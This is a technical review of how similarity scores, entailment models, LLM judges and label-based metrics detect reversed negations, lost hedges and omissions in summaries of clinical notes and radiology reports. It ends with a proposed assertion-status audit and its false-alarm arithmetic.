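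Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same problem in working software. An AI agent system had a check that was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction changed the original's meaning. It raised an alarm if the similarity between the two fell below 0.60. Frias tried 56 edits that changed the meaning, and all of them scored at least 0.83, so the check caught none. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug", and scored 0.96.

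Embeddings do carry some information about negation, though. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by changing most of the words, so a score that mainly tracks wording will rate the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias matched reversals and paraphrases for how many words they shared with the original, the two best of nine encoder set-ups rated the paraphrase as closer than the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons.

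Real summaries aren't matched in this way, so even a good encoder needs a different cut-off for different texts. The best cut-offs for closely worded and loosely worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56. These figures are rough because they come from one researcher's sets of sentences, with only 10 pairs per condition.

### Training a metric to respond to "not"

BLEURT uses BERT to encode a reference and a candidate text, then predicts a quality score between 0 and 1. Its training data included human ratings of translations. *This is not correct!* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) shows that a later version, BLEURT-20, scored a sentence 0.67 even though it reversed the meaning of its reference.

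That is a single example, but the earlier tests they cite had similar results. In a test with only 20 pairs, Leung and colleagues found that BERT-based metrics gave high similarity scores to negated sentences. Karpinska and colleagues and Sai and colleagues ran larger tests with many kinds of planted error, and most metrics detected negations poorly. When Koch and colleagues damaged sentences step by step, scores fell for other kinds of damage but stayed fairly high for negation.

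Anschütz and colleagues then trained a metric, NegBLEURT, to handle negation better. They collected 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them reversals with a target score of 0 and half paraphrases with a target of 1. They added human-rated translations so that the metric would still respond to other errors, and trained a very small version of BLEURT on the combined data.

On a benchmark of damaged translations, negating a sentence had 19% as much effect on BLEURT-20's score as replacing it with an unrelated sentence. For NegBLEURT, which was meant to fix this weakness, the figure was 57%. But NegBLEURT was less sensitive to getting a person's gender wrong, an error that also matters in a medical note. By the same comparison, the effect of that error fell from 12% to 1%.

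A metric trained on this data may also learn to lower the score whenever only one of the two texts contains a negation. This rule could work well on the data, because a general paraphrasing program wrote the harmless versions, and Anschütz and colleagues describe no step to ensure that some of them used a negation to say the same thing. But it would wrongly mark down "no abnormality in the lungs" as a summary of "the lungs are clear".

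*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) extends this kind of repair to hedges by training an encoder on examples of both negation and hedging. The paper compares this encoder with other models, including an encoder from Anschütz and colleagues.

### Asking questions, testing entailment and prompting a judge

A question-answering metric generates questions from the summary, answers them from the source and compares those answers with the summary's. Suppose the summary states that the patient has a history of chest pain, but the source reads "no history of chest pain". For the question "What does the patient have a history of?", a model that extracts short answers may pick "chest pain" from the source. The answers then match, and the metric misses the error. The question "Does the patient have a history of chest pain?" would expose the error if the model answered "no".

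The success of a question-based metric depends on which questions it generates. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found that scores from one such metric, QuestEval, didn't meaningfully improve when people corrected the errors in a summary.

Entailment metrics check claims more directly. SummaC, a widely used one, compares every sentence in the summary with every sentence in the source. In its simplest form, it keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages them:

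score = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(dᵢ, sⱼ)

Here E(dᵢ, sⱼ) is how strongly source sentence dᵢ supports summary sentence sⱼ, and m is the number of sentences in the summary. If a summary drops a "no", the metric can miss the error at any of three steps. First, the entailment model may misread the negation. Second, keeping only the best score for each summary sentence may hide a contradiction the model detected. For example, if a note records no chest pain but also explains what to do if chest pain develops, a summary sentence reporting chest pain can still score highly if the model mistakes that advice for support. Finally, averaging across summary sentences dilutes any remaining error.

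Gharsallah and colleagues cite a comparison across 11 datasets in which entailment and question-answering metrics did best, well ahead of BERTScore and word overlap. But the advantage of entailment metrics may not carry over to new text. The entailment model that Frias substituted for the similarity check separated harmful edits from faithful ones fairly well on one set of instructions (0.83, where 0.5 is chance) but hardly at all on a set from a separate writing session (0.53).

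An LLM judge can check for any kind of error, but it may rely on facts learned in training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini on Wikipedia articles that had been altered to contain false claims. In 3.1% of cases, it gave a higher score to a true statement that contradicted the altered article than to a false one that matched it. With accurate articles, it scored the unsupported statement higher in only 0.2% of cases.

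The same tendency could lead a judge to accept a summary that lists "chest pain" for a heart attack patient who denied having any, though Ramprasad and Wallace didn't test clinical cases.

### One reversed claim among twenty

Averaging can hide an error even when a metric checks every claim perfectly. If each claim scores 1 or 0, a summary that reverses one of its 20 claims averages 0.95. A 20-claim summary whose only error is a trivial unsupported remark would get the same score as one that turned a drug allergy into "no known allergies".

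Real metrics make the error even harder to see. Suppose a summary has 20 claims and its score is their average. If the correct claims average 0.9 and the one reversed claim scores 0.1, the summary scores 0.86 instead of 0.90. An ordinary change of wording could easily produce the same difference.

An alternative is to flag a summary if any single claim fails, but small error rates then add up. If a metric wrongly rejects 2% of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰) of summaries in which all 20 claims are correct. This rule needs a very accurate check, or it has to apply only to the most important claims.

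### When a correct "not" lowers the score

Metrics can also give a faithful summary a lower score because of negation. Ramprasad and Wallace reworded summaries without intending to change their meaning. In one sentence, an author who "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day became one who "did not realize" the test "was not on the day they thought". Such changes often lowered the scores from UniEval and MiniCheck, two models trained specifically to evaluate text. GPT-4o-mini was also somewhat sensitive to these changes, but less so.

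Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran a similar test on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. They scored six metrics before and after seven kinds of edit that should have made no difference. The edits were:

- paraphrasing
- simplifying
- swapping in synonyms
- using a narrower vocabulary
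- rewording with an equivalent negation
- shortening the summary further
- adding an unrelated sentence from the source.

UniEval failed on the equivalent negations in all three datasets. MiniCheck's scores barely changed with most of the edits, but it performed poorly on these negations, especially in court judgments. Scores from AlignScore, another trained metric, also dropped sharply on them in the legal texts, and the two versions of SummaC were less affected.

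Some of these drops may be justified, because GPT-4o wrote the edited versions and may sometimes have changed the meaning by accident. Mujahid and colleagues checked the edits with an entailment model, but that is a weak safeguard because entailment models can get negation wrong too. Double negatives are also harder for people to follow, which might justify a lower score for readability but not for faithfulness.

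Correct summaries of clinical notes often add or remove a negation. For example, "afebrile" becomes "no fever", and "normal heart sounds" becomes "no murmur" (which is narrower but usually fair). A metric that penalizes these changes would favor summaries that copy the original wording, and could lead a developer to reject a better model.

### Why a metric needs two tests

A test of a faithfulness metric needs both reversals and harmless edits, because a metric that flags every "not" would score well on reversals alone, and one that flags nothing would score well on harmless edits alone. The similarity check that Frias audited flagged none of 15 faithful rewrites, so it would have looked perfect if the audit had not also included 56 harmful edits.

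Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into two measurements for LLM judges: the share of harmless edits after which a judge keeps its verdict, and the share of real changes after which it switches its verdict. They argue against combining the two. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 100% and 0%, and one that switches its verdict after any edit scores 0% and 100%, so both average 50% even though neither is useful.

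The researchers applied the idea to scientific claims, asking seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Three people independently confirmed which edits made a claim stronger. The researchers also set each judge's cut-off so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

| Edit | Judges changed their verdict |
|---|---|
| Harmless change of format, style or word order | 5.5% |
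| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Claim widened to a larger population | 29.9% |
| Single observation restated as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| Claim extended to a new area | 44.5% |
| Quantifier strengthened, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |

The judges were worst at detecting lost hedges, missing almost four in five. The best judge overall, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56% of the real changes, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, to 9%. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current ones may do better. A slight drop in a judge's score that didn't cross the cut-off would also count as a miss.

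The test didn't involve summaries or reversed polarity, so the 21% isn't a detection rate for modality hardening in clinical notes. The paper's abstract reports how asking for accuracy affects two kinds of overclaiming, but its results section lists those effects as not measured.

### Why judges miss deleted denials

The most detailed evidence on judges of clinical notes comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which the researchers behind the census of AI scribes published in August 2026. They built pairs of notes that differed by a single error, which was something added or altered in 202 pairs and the omission of a fact established in the consultation in the other 293.

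They tested eight versions of a judge. Some checked only whether the note's content was supported, while others also checked whether anything was missing. Some gave a yes-or-no verdict and others a score out of 10, and each was asked either once or eight times. The table shows how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Error in the flawed note | Range across the eight judges |
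|---|---|
| Something added or altered | 0.79–0.94 |
| Something omitted | 0.50–0.63 |

When a summary loses a denial, the error can be either a false statement or an omission. If "denies chest pain" becomes "chest pain", a judge can check the false symptom against the transcript. If the whole phrase disappears, every remaining sentence may be correct, and a judge that checks them one by one will miss the omission.

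The researchers' grading guide gives an example of such an omission and classes it as critical. In the example, a doctor attributes a patient's chest pain to a muscle because the patient denied any symptoms of heart disease. Without those denials, the next clinician can't see why the doctor ruled out the heart.

The high scores for added and altered content pool many kinds of error, so they don't show how well judges detect reversed polarity in particular. Ranking a flawed note against its error-free version is also easier than judging one note alone, and in practice nobody has the error-free version. On a separate set of medical texts in which doctors had labelled the errors, one of the better judges ranked 83% of pairs correctly but detected only 51% of the flawed texts when the researchers allowed it to flag 10% of the correct ones. That judge had no source to check against, which made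 its task harder.

The judges were almost useless at detecting omissions in single notes. The best judge that gave a score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. All eight judges ran without reasoning. Giving one of them a large reasoning budget helped but didn't solve the problem, raising its ranking score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set.

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that LLM judges are unreliable at detecting hallucinations in clinical summaries and sometimes agree with experts less than BERTScore does. It also warns that a judge may overlook the errors of a summariser from the same model family, because the two share weaknesses.

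### Listing the facts first

"Is anything missing?" is a hard question because it doesn't tell the judge what to look for. The researchers got better results by splitting the task into steps:

1. A model lists the facts established in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes weak or repeated facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A judge checks whether the note contains each fact.
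4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

On a smaller set of pairs, a simpler version with only the listing and checking steps ranked 79% of omission pairs correctly. An ordinary judge given a list of facts but asked for one overall score ranked only 63% correctly. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact.

Averaging lost much of that improvement. Notes with an omission contained 92.9% of the listed facts on average and clean notes contained 95.3%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the percentage. At the same false alarm rate (2.1%), averaging caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

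On the full set, the rule caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A reasoning model given a single long prompt to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. Both results are gains, but both methods still missed most omissions, and neither worked well when the deleted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

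On real notes from commercial scribes, false alarms rose to 22% for the rule and 44% for the single prompt. Some of those alarms may be correct, because the strict standard used to clear the notes in the census probably missed omissions.

Checking only for missing facts doesn't catch invented ones, because a note can contain every listed fact and an invented one as well. Used as a score, the share of facts found ranked only 66% of the pairs with added or altered content correctly, worse than any of the eight ordinary judges. The single prompt ranked 98% of those pairs correctly. A developer who scores notes by the share of facts found therefore needs a second check for unsupported content.

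The list also has to record the status of each finding. If the list contains "chest pain" instead of "denies chest pain", a note that omits "denies" will pass. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) partly does this by having a GPT-5 judge extract each finding's certainty, location and severity before comparing texts.

### When the reference has already lost the hedge

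Metrics that compare a summary with a human-written reference depend on the reference being right. The same researchers audited 98 reference notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations, and found at least one important discrepancy with the transcript in every note. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

Most of the discrepancies were missing facts, but in 163 of the 1,733 of any importance, an uncertain statement became more certain in the note. In one, a clinician told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), and the note recorded a definite diagnosis, which clearly changes the meaning. The totals may be too high, because a single model audited the notes to a strict standard and one of the collections contains deliberately brief notes.

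A reference summary that leaves out a hedge penalises a faithful summary that keeps it. Suppose the reference says "small contusion". A summary that also says "small contusion" gets a ROUGE-1 score of 1, while the more accurate "possible small contusion" gets 0.8. An entailment model or an LLM judge doesn't help if it compares the summary with the same reference. Comparing the summary with the transcript avoids this problem, but the metric then has to handle a much longer and messier text.

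### Choosing a system and approving a note

Automatic scores are more useful for comparing systems than for approving individual notes. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a competition that ranked systems by how well the medical terms in their notes matched those in reference notes written by a language model. A second ranking came from an LLM judge, which split each note into claims and checked them against the transcript. Across 21 entries, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91.

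Matching terms can't reliably distinguish "chest pain" from "no chest pain", but a system that picks the right terms probably also makes fewer errors of other kinds. This could explain why the two measures agree when systems are compared over many notes. The paper warns that they may agree less well on individual notes, and that both depend on language models.

A high average score from an entailment metric or a judge is reasonable evidence that the source supports most of a summary's claims. It doesn't show that the summary kept every denial and hedge, or that it included everything important. A high ROUGE score shows only that the summary uses much the same words as the reference.

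The competition's judge also reported, as a separate figure, the share of claims that contradicted the transcript. This is more informative than a single average because it shows developers whether a system with a good overall score still reverses findings. Someone checking an individual note also needs to know which claim failed and which source sentence it conflicts with.

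## How assertion labels can be used to audit a summary

An audit of assertion status pairs each finding in a summary with the same finding in the source and checks whether its status changed. It lists each conflict with the two sentences involved, rather than giving one average score. Researchers have already built and tested most of the steps, though usually for other purposes.

### The audit step by step

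1. Extract the findings from the source and the summary, keeping the sentence each one came from.
2. Match findings that refer to the same problem, ignoring status, so that "no fever" in one text pairs with "febrile" in the other.
3. Label both sides of each pair as present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional or someone else's.
4. Count the pairs for each combination of labels, such as absent in the source and present in the summary.
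5. Weight each change by the harm it could do.
6. Send the changed pairs to a reviewer, the most harmful first.

The example note from the beginning reads "Denies chest pain. Possible pneumonia on X-ray. Mother had breast cancer. Return if fever develops." Suppose a faulty summary reads "The patient has pneumonia and a history of breast cancer." The audit gives:

| Finding | Status in the note | Status in the summary | Result |
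|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Absent | Not mentioned | Unmatched |
| Pneumonia | Possible | Present | Changed, send for review |
| Breast cancer | Someone else's | Present | Changed, send for review |
| Fever | Hypothetical | Not mentioned | Unmatched |

None of the six labels covers past illness, so the cancer counts as present. The audit catches both false statements. It can't check the chest pain or the fever, because the summary has no second label to compare for either.

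The matching step has to ignore assertion status. If it did not pair "effusion" with "no effusion", a reversal would show up as one missing finding and one added finding, and the reviewer would have to work out that they belong together. For a long record, the audit also needs the date of each mention. If a patient denied chest pain on Monday and reported it on Tuesday, there has to be a rule for which mention the summary should agree with.

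The simplest way to weight errors in a summary is by the direction of the change alone. *ClinicalBench* proposes a score in which reporting an absent condition as present counts double and every other error counts once, but treats the factor of two as an untested default. The weight should also depend on the finding, because changing a penicillin allergy to "no known allergies" would count only once under this score and could be fatal.

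Grades of harm are uncertain. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a clinician reviewed ten missing facts that a model had graded critical, and agreed with only one of the grades when grading blind and with six after considering the model's reasoning. Reviewers can use such grades to decide what to read first, but the grades aren't reliable enough to set a pass mark.

Some radiologists already use software that does something like the final step. *RadCLARE* describes a system that highlights suspected errors in a finished report and alerts the radiologist. The monthly error rate fell after the system was introduced in June 2023, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

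### Label scores in radiology

When radiology researchers test models that write reports from scans, they compare the labels for each generated report with those for a radiologist's report on the same scan. One common score, CheXbert F1, uses a labeller that looks for 14 kinds of finding in each report. *RadEval* (2025) explains that the score measures how well the two reports agree on which findings are present or absent. A newer labeller, SRR-BERT, covers 55 kinds of finding.

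A short list of labels leaves much of a summary unchecked. *LaB-RAG* (2024) gives an example of a real report in which the labeller found only an enlarged heart and a support device. Two models' versions of the report had the same two labels, so both scored a perfect 1.0, even though both contained errors that could affect how a doctor interprets the scan.

A score based on presence and absence also needs a rule for uncertain findings. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) counted them as positive when testing a labeller for models' written reasoning. Under that rule, "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" get the same label, so the audit above would miss a summary that dropped "possible".

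RadGraph F1 compares reports using the RadGraph model, which turns each report into a network of findings and body parts and labels each finding as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. According to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, a finding counts as a match only if its wording and label both agree, and the final score averages the F1 for findings and body parts with the F1 for the relations between them. A lost hedge therefore lowers the score, but so does every other mismatch, so an auditor can't identify the cause from the score alone.

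Yu and colleagues tested these scores against radiologists' judgements. According to the review *Faithful AI in Medicine*, CheXpert F1, which is based on the same 14 findings, didn't track them, while RadGraph F1 was more reliable. RadGraph F1 may still not be very reliable, since *GREEN* (2024) describes RadGraph's correlation with radiologists as low.

Radiologists' error counts are also an inconsistent standard. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a dataset in which six radiologists had counted the errors in generated reports. For clinically significant errors, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the kind of error and the set of reports. Li and colleagues therefore made their own test from pairs of reports with known differences. CheXbert F1 gave similar scores to serious and trivial errors. RadGraph F1 separated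 them better but also penalised harmless rewording.

*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing score closest to this audit. A language model rewrites the two reports being compared as short sentences with one finding each, then pairs the sentences that are clinically compatible. It is not allowed to pair sentences that can't both be true, so "effusion" gets no credit if the other report has "no effusion". A fixed formula then computes the score, giving abnormal findings more weight.

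In 597 of 599 tests, a rewrite with a synonym scored better than one with an antonym. Yang and colleagues also damaged 2,448 real reports in increasing steps, and the score ranked all five versions correctly for 82% of them. These are good results, but on planted errors, which may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes. The score is also designed to rate a report, so it leaves a reversed finding unmatched. An audit would have to pair the reversed finding with the original and then record the conflict.

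### Checking a summary against the patient's record

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, December 2025) describes a checker that makes its decisions by fixed rules. The checker breaks the summary and the record into claims, each with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. It then compares embeddings to find the claim in the record most similar to each claim in the summary.

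The program then runs six checks. The negation check searches both claims for cues such as "no", "denies" and "ruled out". It fails the pair if the attributes agree but only one claim is negated. For example, "No evidence of pneumonia" in a summary would fail against "treated for pneumonia" in the record. The other checks cover numbers, the order of events, states that can't occur together, treatments that a diagnosis implies, and omissions.

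The negation check alone would miss both errors in the example. Neither "possible pneumonia" nor "mother had breast cancer" contains a negation cue, so the rule classifies both as plain affirmative statements, like those in the faulty summary.

Zeba and colleagues tested the whole program on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries. Their published percentages imply these counts:

| | Program flagged it | Program passed it |
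|---|---|---|
| Claim not supported by the record | 656 | 288 |
| Claim supported by the record | 502 | 2,340 |

About 57% of the flags were right, and the program missed 31% of the unsupported claims. Clinicians had reviewed the extracted claims, so a fully automatic version might do worse.

Two of the results are hard to explain. A quarter of all claims were unsupported by these counts, yet two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the record. And when Zeba and colleagues removed the negation check, the share of supported claims that passed fell from 82% to 71%. Under their rules, a claim passes only if it fails no check, so removing one should never cause more claims to fail. They don't report how many reversals the negation check caught, so we can learn little about that check from this test.

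*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to check a text against the patient's record. The system splits the text into statements and retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the record for each one. The model then classifies each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts. The system assigns no assertion labels, but it could catch both errors in the example, because "possible pneumonia" doesn't fully support "the patient has pneumonia".

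Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some by doctors and some by a model. Three clinicians judged each statement, and their majority view served as the right answer, with further review when all three disagreed. The best results for the model's summaries were:

| Agreement | Whole sentences | Single claims |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact with the clinicians' consensus | 92.7% | 88.8% |
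| One clinician with another | 84.7% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison doesn't establish that. A consensus reduces the effect of individual errors, so a typical clinician would probably also agree with the consensus more often than with another clinician.

Most of the agreement also comes from statements that the record clearly supports. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time on statements from the model's summaries that at least one clinician judged "not supported". An audit is meant to find these statements, so some disputes will remain however good the software is.

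VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things that weren't in the available notes. Agreement was about 79% even with the two negative verdicts merged. A clinician who adds first-hand knowledge to an AI draft could trigger false alarms in the same way.

Splitting sentences into claims can also distort a negation. One summary stated that several tests, including a heart ultrasound, showed no evidence of three conditions. From this, the model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, although a heart ultrasound can't detect one. A labeller would correctly mark the infection as absent, but the claim attributes the finding to the wrong test.

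### Do labels help a model read a record?

The audit assumes that explicit labels are useful to downstream software. *ClinicalBench* tested this with EpiKG, which stores each fact in a patient's record with its assertion status and time. A language model then answers questions using the facts EpiKG retrieves.

If a system treats every mention as present, its accuracy on status can't exceed 1 − *f*, where *f* is the share of mentions with another status. For the ClinicalBench records, *f* was 15.7%, which gives the 84.3% limit mentioned at the beginning.

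This limit applies to labelling, not to a model that can read "denies" in the original note. Counting individual mentions would raise the limit to 88.5%, because only 11.5% of them had another status. EpiKG's own labeller assigned these statuses, so both figures include its mistakes.

The main test had 400 questions about 43 patients. Claude Opus 4.6 answered them under several conditions:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
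|---|---|
| The question alone | 21.8% |
| Retrieved facts and passages, without labels | 50.0% |
| The same, with labels for status and time | 46.2% |
| Labels, with retrieval matched to the question by keywords | 60.2% |
| Labels, with retrieval matched to the known question type | 68.5% |
| All the notes, without labels | 59.2% |

Adding labels alone slightly lowered overall accuracy, though the drop could be due to chance. Accuracy on questions about negation rose from 66% to 89%, but accuracy on questions about the order of events fell from 55% to 10%. Labels improved overall accuracy only when EpiKG also matched its retrieval to the question. For example, when a question asked what changed between two hospital stays, EpiKG compared the facts from each stay.

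Keyword matching, the realistic version, did only one point better than giving the model all the notes. The test also didn't include matched retrieval without labels, so the labels may have contributed little to the overall gain. But an audit only involves checking assertion status, and the labels clearly helped with that.

The study has serious weaknesses. Alex Stinard, its only author, designed both the system and the test, and founded a start-up that may use the technology. Stinard audited the reference answers for 120 of the questions and found that 56% were defective. Two outside physicians found defects in 61% and 64% of the answers they checked. A frequent cause was a labeller that marked "history of heart failure" as a resolved illness, when doctors normally use the phrase for a chronic one.

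The percentages in the table come from a program that searched the answers for keywords. On 15 questions about changes between stays, it marked every answer from the full system correct, but Stinard judged none of them fully correct. In a better-controlled comparison, the two outside physicians both accepted 46% of the full system's answers and 24% of the answers the model gave without the record. This comparison supports giving a model the record, but it doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

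### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate labeller produces mostly false alarms when real errors are rare. Suppose an audit covers 2,000 matched findings, each either present or absent, and the summaries reversed 20 of them (1%) and left 1,980 unchanged. Suppose also that each label is right 95% of the time and that labelling errors are independent.

An unchanged finding sets off an alarm when exactly one of its two labels is wrong:

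2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and 0.095 × 1,980 ≈ 188 false alarms

A reversed finding sets off an alarm when both labels are right or both are wrong:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and 0.905 × 20 ≈ 18 true alarms

Checking only the 206 flagged pairs, instead of all 2,000, is worthwhile if the reviewer stays attentive, because those pairs include 18 of the 20 reversals. But only about one flagged pair in eleven is a real reversal, and many people would stop paying attention after ten false alarms in a row.

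The errors probably wouldn't be independent. A summary often copies the source's wording, so a labeller that mislabels a phrase in the source may mislabel it the same way in the summary. The two wrong labels then match, and no false alarm occurs. If the labeller repeats half its errors in this way, false alarms drop to 99.

The sentences that a summariser gets wrong may also be hard for the labeller, especially if both use the same model, and the audit can miss the errors they share. Suppose the summariser misses an unusual denial and writes "chest pain". If the labeller also misses the denial, it labels the finding "present" in both the source and the summary, and the audit finds no conflict. If the labeller misreads half of the 20 source findings that the summaries reversed, the audit flags only 10 of the reversals.

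A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. In one case in the table, the reviewer gets an alarm only if a second labeller, also 95% accurate and fully independent, flags the problem too.

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller, independent errors | 18 | 188 | 9% |
| Half of its errors repeated in the other text | 18 | 99 | 15% |
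| Half of the reversed source findings misread | 10 | 188 | 5% |
| Second independent labeller must agree | 16 | 18 | 48% |
| One labeller, 99.5% accurate | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The second labeller removes 170 false alarms and about two true ones. But if it repeated half of the first labeller's false alarms, at least 94 would remain. Two labellers trained on the same hospital notes could easily share that many false alarms. A different kind of check, such as an LLM judge that reads the surrounding text, is more likely to make different errors.

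The assumed 95% is realistic for plain denials in familiar notes but optimistic for hedges. A physician checked 189 labels assigned by EpiKG's labeller and agreed with 89.4% of them. The sample deliberately included many rare labels, and weighting the results by how often the labeller uses each label raises the figure to about 97%. But the physician rejected half of the "possible" labels, usually because the finding was present. Alarms about lost hedges would therefore be less reliable than alarms about reversals.

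The assumed error rate of 1% may be too high. Asgari and colleagues found negation errors in 0.43% of the sentences in notes written by an older model. At that rate, the audit would raise about 8 true alarms and 189 false ones. The program from Zeba and colleagues would do worse even if 1% of claims were wrong. If it kept the detection and false alarm rates from its own test, it would raise about 14 true alarms and 350 false ones in 2,000 claims.

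The number of alarms is also a bad estimate of how many errors a summariser makes. In the first case, labels differ for about 10% of findings, ten times the true error rate. Subtracting the expected false alarms would require knowing the labeller's accuracy very precisely. If it were 94.5% instead of 95%, labelling errors would produce about 208 alarms even with no reversals. To estimate the error rate, people have to check a sample of the pairs that raised alarms and a sample of those that didn't.

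### What matching labels can hide

Findings with no match in the other text need a separate review. An unmatched finding in the summary may be an invention, and one in the source may be an important omission. LLM judges are poor at noticing omissions, so a list of unmatched source findings is useful even though most of them will be details that the summary rightly left out.

How much an omission matters also depends on the kind of document. *RadAgent* (2026) points out that when a radiology report doesn't mention a problem, readers generally assume the radiologist didn't see it. Dropping "no effusion" from a summary therefore changes little, but dropping "small effusion" implies that there was no effusion. When consultation notes don't mention a problem, it more often means that nobody knows whether the patient has it.

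When the source is a conversation, a labeller that works one sentence at a time can miss that a clinician withdrew a suggestion, such as the thumb splint in the audit by Fox and colleagues. To avoid this, it would have to read the whole conversation and label only the final decision.

That example also needs different labels. The i2b2 project designed its six labels for medical problems, so none of them covers a planned test or an offered drug. To catch plans recorded as done, an audit needs labels such as planned, offered, done and refused.

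The audit also does not check who observed a finding, so it would miss errors like the scribe recording a patient's telephone description of a rash as an examination finding. Labelling each finding with its observer would expose this error, but the labeller could also get the observer wrong.

The label "possible" covers different degrees of certainty, so an audit that compares only labels can miss a change from one degree to another. In an example from Li and colleagues, "a possible infiltrate is suggested" becomes "an infiltrate is likely present". They consider that change insignificant, and the audit would pass it if both sentences got the label "possible". But it would also pass a change from a remote possibility to a probable diagnosis, which could affect treatment.

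Splitting "possible" into "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" would catch more of these changes. But annotators already disagree about what counts as "possible", so a finer scale would probably add false alarms. In another pair from Li and colleagues, "no pleural effusion is seen" becomes "there is no definite pleural effusion". They count this change as harmless, but a labeller could reasonably mark the first as absent and the second as possible.

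### Law, news and science

The six steps and the arithmetic of false alarms would also apply in other fields, but the labels would have to change. In a court case, the important difference is often between what one side alleges, what the other side denies and what the court finds. A summary of a judgment can correctly report that the buyer alleges the brakes failed and that the seller denies it. An audit that gave each event only one status would flag this as a contradiction, so each label also has to include who made the claim.

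News summaries also need labels that show who vouches for a claim, because a summary can shorten "police say he started the fire" to "he started the fire". If a council "is considering" closing a school and the summary reports that the school "will close", labels that separate plans under consideration from those decided or carried out would reveal the change.

In summaries of scientific papers, assertion labels could catch "may reduce" becoming "reduces". They wouldn't catch the loss of "in this sample", because that changes only the group the result covers. The audit would also have to extract the population and conditions of each finding and compare them between the paper and the summary. It would need separate labels for "found no significant difference" and "found that there is no difference", since a small study can easily miss a real effect.

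Medicine and biology also have existing labelled text in the i2b2 notes and the BioScope corpus. A law firm or newsroom could define its own labels and prompt a language model to apply them, but it would first have to label a few hundred of its own sentences by hand to measure how often the model is correct.
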